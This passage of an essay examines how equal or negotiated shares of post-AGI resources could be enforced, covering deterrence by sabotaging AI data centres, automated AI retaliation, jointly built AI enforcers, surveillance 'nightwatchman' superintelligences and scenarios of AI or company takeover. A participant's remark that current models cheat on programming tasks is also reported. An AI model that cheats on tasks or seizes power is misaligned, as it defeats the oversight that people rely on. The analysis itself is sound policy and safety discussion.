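A waiting period is the mildest remedy. It gives people time to learn what they have and prevents panic sales. It needs a rule against selling in advance. Without one, if claims become tradable in 30 years, a buyer who wants a 5 percent return would pay only 23 cents now for each dollar a claim will be worth then, so desperate sellers would do even worse than with no waiting period. The main drawback is that a waiting period blocks trades like Annie and Bob's, which only work while the outcome is uncertain.

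The critic of *AI 2040* would make the shares inalienable, so owners couldn't sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. American law already treats Social Security benefits and most pension rights similarly. Such a ban reliably stops people from losing their shares in a bad bargain, but it also blocks trades that could leave both sides much better off. If Carla and Dev had each started with half of every galaxy, a ban on trade would have left Carla with 80 percent of what she wanted instead of 100, and Dev with 50 percent instead of 99.9. The critic expects nearly everyone would find some use for a share, such as mining it and sending the output home. That could work for an asteroid, but many reachable galaxies are so far away that nothing a ship sent back after arriving could ever reach Earth.

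Short leases would recover some of the lost gains. A person who rents out her share for 20 years can make a bad deal, but she gets the share back. A drafter could also avoid the problem of the 439 heirs by having each share lapse when its holder dies and giving newborns their own shares. However, inalienability doesn't prevent inequality that comes from differences in saving and returns. Two people with identical shares that neither can sell may still invest the income differently, and after 500 years one could own 148 times as many other assets as the other.

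One compromise is to cap how much of their share people can sell. If the cap is a fifth, everyone keeps at least 80 percent of an equal share, and buyers can still assemble large holdings. It makes sense to ban the sale of sunlight and other resources of the solar system, where a monopoly would give its owner power over everyone else, and to let people trade distant galaxies more freely.

Staged release protects people from a single mistake. If a tenth of the resources become available in each of ten rounds, someone who sells her entire first-round claim still has nine-tenths of her share to come, and she will know more about its value when it arrives. Winners of the early rounds will have more money in later ones, so each round should give everyone the same number of bidding tokens, which people can't buy from one another. Delay is much more wasteful for sunlight than for galaxies, because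 any sunlight that isn't collected today is lost.

Of these remedies, only recurring taxes act directly on unequal saving, returns and luck. Suppose everyone starts equal, but 1 percent of people have wealth that grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. Without a tax, that group would own about 60 percent of all wealth after 500 years, and its share would keep growing. An annual wealth tax, with the revenue shared equally, takes more from a rich person than it returns to her. The gap stops growing once this net loss cancels her advantage.

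| Annual tax on wealth | Long-run share of the faster-growing 1 percent | What others own on average, compared with an equal share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nearly everything | Almost nothing |
| 0.5% | 51% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 2% | 99% |

So the tax has to be at least about as large as the difference in growth. A tax of half a point still lets the favoured group own half of everything.

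This is continuous interference, as Nozick would say. He asks why anyone who would limit how long people may keep what others gave them doesn't confiscate it immediately. Immediate confiscation would deny people the benefit of having it in the meantime. With a 1 percent tax, Chamberlain would still have $247,500 of his $250,000 after a year, even if he earned nothing on it. If the shares came with the tax attached from the beginning, the tax also doesn't take back anything people received, because they were free to spend their shares but nobody was ever entitled to accumulate wealth untaxed.

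The practical objection is harder to answer. As Forethought points out, governments on Earth can tax people because they can force them to pay, and distance makes forcing payment very difficult between galaxies. Word that a settler in Andromeda had stopped paying would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth. Any tax on a distant galaxy would need a collector there, so the rules would have to be in place before the ships leave.

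## Enforcing the shares

Any promise about shares needs an enforcer. A tax on distant galaxies, for example, would need a collector there. Courts and police enforce promises within a country, but nobody enforces them on governments, and after AGI nobody may be able to enforce them on whoever controls the strongest AI. Guaranteeing equal shares might therefore require an enforcer stronger than everyone else combined, which would be frightening to build.

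### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that only an overwhelming power can keep the peace. Applied to a division of resources, his argument goes like this:

1. Each party wants more than its share, or fears that another party does.
2. Some party could gain by seizing more, and the others couldn't stop it.
3. Promises don't change this, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words".
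4. Everyone therefore arms, and anyone who expects an attack has reason to strike first.
5. Only a power that nobody can resist ends this, so secure shares require one.

Enforcement depends on the second step. If seizing more always left the attacker worse off, even greedy and suspicious parties would leave each other's shares alone.

Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, studied a world in which wealth is the only source of power and any group with more than half of it can take everything. Three people with equal shares aren't safe, because two of them can rob the third and end up with half each. Four people with equal shares are safe, because if three of them robbed the fourth, two of those three could then rob the other, and nobody wants to risk being the next one robbed. An equal division is stable in this model only if the number of owners is a power of two. If 8.2 billion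 people had equal shares, a group of 2^32 of them, or about 4.3 billion, could take everything, nearly doubling their own shares, and then be safe from one another.

The result depends on robbery costing nothing and always succeeding. If robbing the third person destroyed more than a third of all the wealth, the two robbers would end up poorer than before.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when armed parties can coexist without a ruler, each dividing its effort between producing and fighting. A standard way to model such contests gives party 1 a share of

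F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

where F is each side's fighting effort and m measures how decisive fighting is. A party that puts in twice its rival's effort gets 59 percent if m is 0.5 but 89 percent if m is 3. Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if m is low enough and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, got the opposite result for groups whose members would each rather let the others do the fighting. Their reluctance keeps the balance stable even when fighting is decisive. Armies of machines wouldn't be reluctant, so Hirshleifer's more pessimistic result is probably the better guide after AGI.

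Where peace is possible, keeping it may not require a single ruler. In *Designing Political Order*, Abramson, Awad and Kenkel (2025) prove that in their model of anarchic competition, whenever a monopoly of force could keep the peace, several armed parties could too, generally while spending less on arms. This is a serious problem for Hobbes's last step. But a peaceful order with several armed parties needn't be an equal one, and the parties still have to reach it.

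### Balanced growth with retaliation

The United States and China could uphold a division by growing in proportion, with each retaliating if the other grows too fast or grabs resources early. Forethought says this works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single breach would be decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Suppose each power gets 100 units a year while the deal holds. A cheater gets 150 a year until the other side notices, and after that both get 60. If δ is the value today of a unit next year, and cheating goes unnoticed for n years, neither side gains by cheating as long as

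δ^n ≥ (150 − 100) / (150 − 60) ≈ 0.56

Good inspection can keep a deal going even when both sides are very impatient. If the other side notices cheating within a year, the deal survives as long as both sides value a unit next year at 56 percent or more of a unit today. If it takes ten years to notice, they have to value it at about 94 percent or more.

Suppose that after a year of cheating, the cheater has some chance of taking everything, which means 200 units a year forever. If that chance is above about 29 percent, the deal will fail however patient the powers are, because a patient power also cares more about the future it might win.

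Arms control has worked best for things that are large and easy to count. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, and the START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building an enormous germ-weapons programme.

Inspectors could count AI chips much as they count missiles, but training methods, like germs, are easy to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies design or make the chips, so the two governments could require them to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors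 to check. But a better training method fits on a memory stick, and if one gives either side a decisive lead, counting chips won't reveal it in time.

A rapid shift in power is a separate danger. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts can lead to war because a party that expects to be much stronger next year can't credibly promise to keep this year's terms. Suppose the two powers are dividing 10,000 units, a war would destroy a fifth of them, and each side values every unit equally. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 4,000 units to each. If China expects its chance of winning to fall to 20 percent next year, ordinary bargaining would give it only 2,600 units, so it does better to fight now. If it expects its chance to fall only to 45 percent, it can expect 4,600 units from bargaining and has no reason to fight.

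The rising side can prevent such a war by limiting its own future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) notes that states often set up demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programmes to reassure a rival. AGI developers could similarly agree to cap their rate of growth, although the leader would give up more than the follower.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also prevent a breach from becoming decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They consider such sabotage relatively easy, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains a similar idea called mutually assured compute destruction. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the proposed treaty would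 place large data centres where the other side could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed, before anyone used them to take a decisive lead.

The nearest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build defences that it said were meant to stop missiles from smaller states.

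Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that deliberate weakness can encourage an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas a Chinese data centre in Canada, or an American one in Mongolia, would be valuable and exposed. Somebody might seize it, or destroy it in a hurry after a false alarm. The data centres would be targets rather than weapons, so a country that lost its own could still hit the other side's with missiles, which partly answers the worry about a first strike. The worry about false alarms is harder to answer, though it would help if each side could switch off the other's chips for a few days before it had to consider blowing them up.

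### Renegotiating in stages

Shorter agreements limit what a single breach can win, but whoever has become stronger can demand better terms each time.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good test because it set shares directly. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so compliance was fairly easy to check. The powers competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty didn't limit how many they could build. By 1934 Japan was stronger and wanted parity, so it gave notice that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

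The Antarctic Treaty has done much better. In 1991 its leading parties agreed to ban mining, and since then any of them could have called a conference to review the treaty, but none has. However, nobody has found anything in Antarctica worth seizing. The treaty has therefore never had to restrain a party with much to gain by breaking it, as an agreement on the Sun's output would have to.

### AI systems that bind their own side

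A threat to retaliate if the deal is broken may not be credible, because by then carrying it out may only make things worse. Forethought suggests that each government could give the decision to an AI that would retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union built a crude version known as Dead Hand, which was meant to launch missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI could respond in proportion, for instance by shutting down a tenth of the offender's compute after a minor breach. Each government could also give an AI the power to damage its own country's systems if that country broke the deal.

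Automated retaliation works only if the other side can check what the AI will do. Inspecting a government's factories is already hard, and finding a hidden instruction in its AI could be much harder. Automation also removes people who might notice a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. If an automatic system had even a 1 percent chance each year of retaliating by mistake, it would be slightly more likely than not to do so within 70 years.

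A government could also use AI to bind itself to a threat, such as starting a war unless it gets 70 percent of everything. If both sides did that, neither could back down. A drafter should therefore allow AI commitments only to terms that both sides have already accepted.

### A jointly built enforcer

The United States and China could instead build an impartial army together, run by AI systems that enforce the treaty. In *Choosing anarchy*, Kim and Wolford (2014) describe the trade-off in this kind of decision: states enforce their own agreements inefficiently, but a third-party enforcer takes resources to set up.

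The enforcer wouldn't have to be certain of winning. In the society of 100 people, the owner of the AI would get 11 units under an equal baseline but 40 by fighting. If being stopped would leave her with nothing, a 73 percent chance of the enforcer stopping her would be enough to deter her. If AGI let her keep 115 units after a fight, the enforcer would need about a 90 percent chance.

Governments came closest to trying joint enforcement in 1946, when the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the authority was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and the plan failed. A joint AI enforcer would face the same problem, because whoever is ahead would have to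 give up their lead before knowing whether the enforcer works.

Forethought cites the European Union as an example of a more gradual approach. Its members merged their trade policy and competition rules, and many adopted a common currency, partly to make war among themselves unthinkable. Two countries that had to run their chip supply together would find it harder to break away. But European integration took decades, and much less was at stake than control of the universe.

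The biggest danger of a joint enforcer is capture, because if it is strong enough to stop either power, whoever controls it can overpower the other. Forethought hopes that an AI enforcer would be much safer than a human army, because both sides could design its motives together, check them and protect them from tampering. Until people can do that, building the enforcer would give each side reason to fear that the other will seize it.

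### Whether property would survive superintelligence

All these arrangements assume that powerful AI will respect human claims. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander calls permanent rule by a few rich owners a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and plenty for everyone. He jokes that even then, the worst that could happen to his readers is owning a moon.

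A sceptical reader of the essay argues that taking such ownership seriously shows a lack of imagination. Property, on this view, is an entry in a government database, backed by force. The Aztecs had gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A superintelligence would be stronger than any government and would have no reason to hand over the universe because of old share certificates. Many superintelligences might respect each other's property to keep the peace, but people wouldn't be parties to that arrangement. Even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

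Alexander agrees in his reply that property might not survive. If AI has hostile goals, nobody gets anything. But he thinks AI could well end up following its company's published instructions and acting roughly like a good remote worker, serving users, obeying the law and deferring to some kind of board. Property could then last because the AI would be working within existing institutions, and there would be little time to replace them. A chief executive who wanted to take over would have to change the AI's instructions openly, or get the staff who train it to change them secretly for months without anyone quitting or telling the government. Alexander notes that people in that job at OpenAI have repeatedly quit, criticized their boss and founded competitors.

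Other participants weren't convinced. One pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't fully absorbed their instructions. Another thought a whole company might cooperate in taking power from the rest of the world, since it wouldn't need to deceive its own staff. Alexander's reply works fairly well against a lone conspirator but less well against a whole company. He and the sceptic both accept that property needs force behind it, but they disagree about who will direct that force. A drafter should therefore write people's shares into the instructions of the AI systems that will enforce them, as well as into law.

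One participant argued that respect for property doesn't require a government, because many animals defend territory and avoid each other's. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this with a game. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 10 units, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that sets it back 30 units. If both fight, each loses 10 units on average. If everyone follows the rule "fight for what you hold, and give way otherwise", each gets 5 on average, while an animal that always fights gets 0. The rule survives without a government, but only because fights are dangerous. An animal that always won without injury would get 10 every time. If superintelligence could defeat people that easily, it would have no reason to follow the rule with them.

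AIs might refrain from robbing humans for fear that their own property would be seized next. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would avoid such theft for this reason. He uses the example of the other 49 American states amending the constitution to seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. Each person elsewhere would get roughly $3,000, but everyone would wonder which state was next and stop investing.

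The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could distinguish between AIs that do useful work and humans who don't. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete and living on its savings, so it wouldn't want a rule that lets others rob the useless. He added that if constant upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete, humans might be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would probably be easier to upgrade, because their workings are easier to inspect than a human brain's.

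AIs' fear that their own property will be taken next protects a small human share much better than a large one. Suppose humans own 10 units and AIs own 100, of which an older group of AIs holds 20. If the AIs took the humans' property and divided it in proportion to their holdings, the older group would gain 2 units. It would do better to leave humans alone if the theft added more than a 9 percent risk of losing everything later. But if humans owned 100 units, the older group would gain 20, and only an added risk above 50 percent would deter it.

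People could keep everything they started with and still see their share of all capital shrink to almost nothing. *Dos Capital*, a critique of predictions about wealth after AGI, argues that if AIs can own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up controlling all of it.

### A guard on every probe

Retaliation becomes almost useless between galaxies. News of a theft in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth, and a fleet sent in response would take at least as long to arrive. Those in other galaxies would also have little reason to contribute to the war. A footnote to Forethought's work on the problem cites an observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to travel from England to Australia.

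In August 2026, Forethought proposed sending the enforcer along, developing an idea from the supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and enforces their rights. The nightwatchman would have the following powers:

- It would keep a decisive strategic advantage in the colony, monitoring industry and any new superintelligences.
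- It would let a probe leave only with a copy of the nightwatchman on board, and would stop wasteful races to claim resources.
- It would prevent theft of other people's resources, astronomical suffering and anything that could destroy the universe.
- It could enforce contracts between distant parties who asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes.
- It would update its rules when a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone, changed them.

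The nightwatchman has to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space, because a guard sent later might never catch up. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could leave without a guard.

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that even one failure is unlikely. With one in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, each one's chance of failing would have to be far below one in 20 billion. No existing system is nearly that reliable, but Forethought thinks backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might eventually make it possible.

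The proposal would also lock in a code of rules. The code could stop moral progress forever if it is too broad or too hard to change, but somebody will find a way around it if it is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought wants people to choose the code only after careful reflection, and by Ord's figures they would lose very little by waiting.

If every nightwatchman is a copy of one design, a single flaw could disable them all. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1 percent chance that every colony loses its protection at once. With 100 independent designs, each guarding 1 percent of the colonies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed, but almost no chance that all are. Variety is better if a failure only lets someone steal nearby stars, but worse if one rogue colony could destroy everything, for instance by triggering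 vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in physics that would spread at the speed of light. A drafter concerned only with shares should therefore prefer variety, but the same nightwatchmen would have to prevent both kinds of harm.

Forethought expects surveillance to be extensive and thinks no government should have this power today. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other, but then nobody would be left to prevent torture.

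A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested testing arrangements closer to home first, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong. Going from the energy humanity uses now to the Sun's entire output would take about thirteen such steps. By then people would know much more about how these guards behave, and they could still correct mistakes within hours.

### If defence is easier than attack

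Defenders may have a large advantage in space. An attacker has to carry everything across enormous distances, while a defender can draw on a whole star. If so, settled galaxies could protect themselves and wouldn't need a nightwatchman to stop theft.

A defensive advantage would protect unequal shares too. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and strength is proportional to resources, two powers are safe from each other as long as each holds more than 25 percent. Such a balance tends to preserve whatever division exists when it begins. Whoever reached a galaxy first could keep it, even if an earlier treaty had promised it to someone else, so the shares would need enforcement most during settlement.

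Strong defences also protect people who do terrible things at home. If a ruler tortured his subjects, no neighbour could stop him. Defences also wouldn't keep out vacuum decay.

### Dictators inside their own portion

An enforceable agreement between the United States and China might give one ruler permanent control over half of all resources. One critic of *AI 2040* worries that a dictator could rule as many as 10^52 future people while a treaty forbids the rest of the world to intervene. States have seized each other's territory far less often since 1945, but the norm against doing so protects dictatorships such as North Korea as much as democracies such as Luxembourg.

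A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* had a similar worry about giving large parts of the universe to religious fanatics. Others replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture, that a right to leave could be added, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their beliefs within a few thousand years. One of them said that the alternative is an all-out contest between ideologies, and that agreements to live and let live have usually worked better. The commenter answered that believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful, and that this practice might spread as people competed to look devout.

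The reply about changing beliefs is the weakest of these, because it relies on history from before anyone had an AI that could prevent such change. The right to leave is more promising, but anyone using it would need a ship, a destination and protection from a ruler who wants people to stay. The right would also be more useful if people held their shares personally. If the government holds all 5,000 of China's units, a Chinese citizen would leave with nothing, but if she could take her share to another jurisdiction, her government would have some reason to treat her well.

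Both protections require an enforcer that can act inside the ruler's territory against his will. Two governments might accept a guard at the border, but neither is likely to sign a treaty that lets a machine overrule it at home. So whoever drafts the treaty may have to choose between an early peace that protects dictators and a better agreement that dictators would refuse to sign.

### How much force each guarantee needs

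Suppose the United States and China each have a strength of 100 and the rest of the world has 20. Allies' strengths add up, and the stronger side wins. The table gives the strength an enforcer needs if it fights alongside the victim.

| Guarantee | Possible attacker | Strength the enforcer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each power's half | The other power | None, if fighting an equal doesn't pay |
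| The rest of the world's share | One power, while the other defends it | None |
| The rest of the world's share | Both powers together | More than 180 |
| A citizen's share inside one power | Her own government | About 100 |
| Any single person's share | Everyone else combined | About 220 |

Only the last guarantee needs an enforcer as strong as everyone else combined. An enforcer with a strength of 180 could already conquer either power on its own, so protecting the rest of the world from both would create most of the danger of capture.

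A larger promised share is also more tempting to seize. Americans and Chinese make up about a fifth of humanity, so under equal shares the United States and China could nearly quintuple their resources by taking everyone else's. If the rest of the world were guaranteed only 5 percent of output, seizing it would make the two powers about 5 percent richer, and even a small risk of sabotage or a quarrel over the proceeds might deter them.

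A balance of power can therefore maintain a division between strong parties, and perhaps a modest minimum for everyone else, as long as compliance is visible and no party becomes much stronger than the others. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* warned that such an arrangement can break down gradually, because people with more property use it to take from people with less, often by changing the law. Overwhelming force is needed to enforce equal shares for people who have no leverage, rights against one's own government, and bans on acts that could destroy everyone.

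An enforcer that strong could abolish equality as easily as uphold it. Skaperdas (2011) argues that many of the states in history roughly fit a model in which a ruler owns the state and runs it for profit, and that self-governing communities have struggled to survive because they had difficulty providing security. This history suggests that it is risky to build the enforcer first and try to make it fair later. Its builders could reduce the risk by requiring several rival parties to consent to any change in its instructions, and by letting it disable weapons and probes but not own resources. Neither precaution helps if the AI itself can't be trusted. Until people can verify that it is trustworthy, a drafter would do better to rely on a balance of power to protect the powers' shares, secure a minimum for everyone else, and leave distant galaxies unclaimed.
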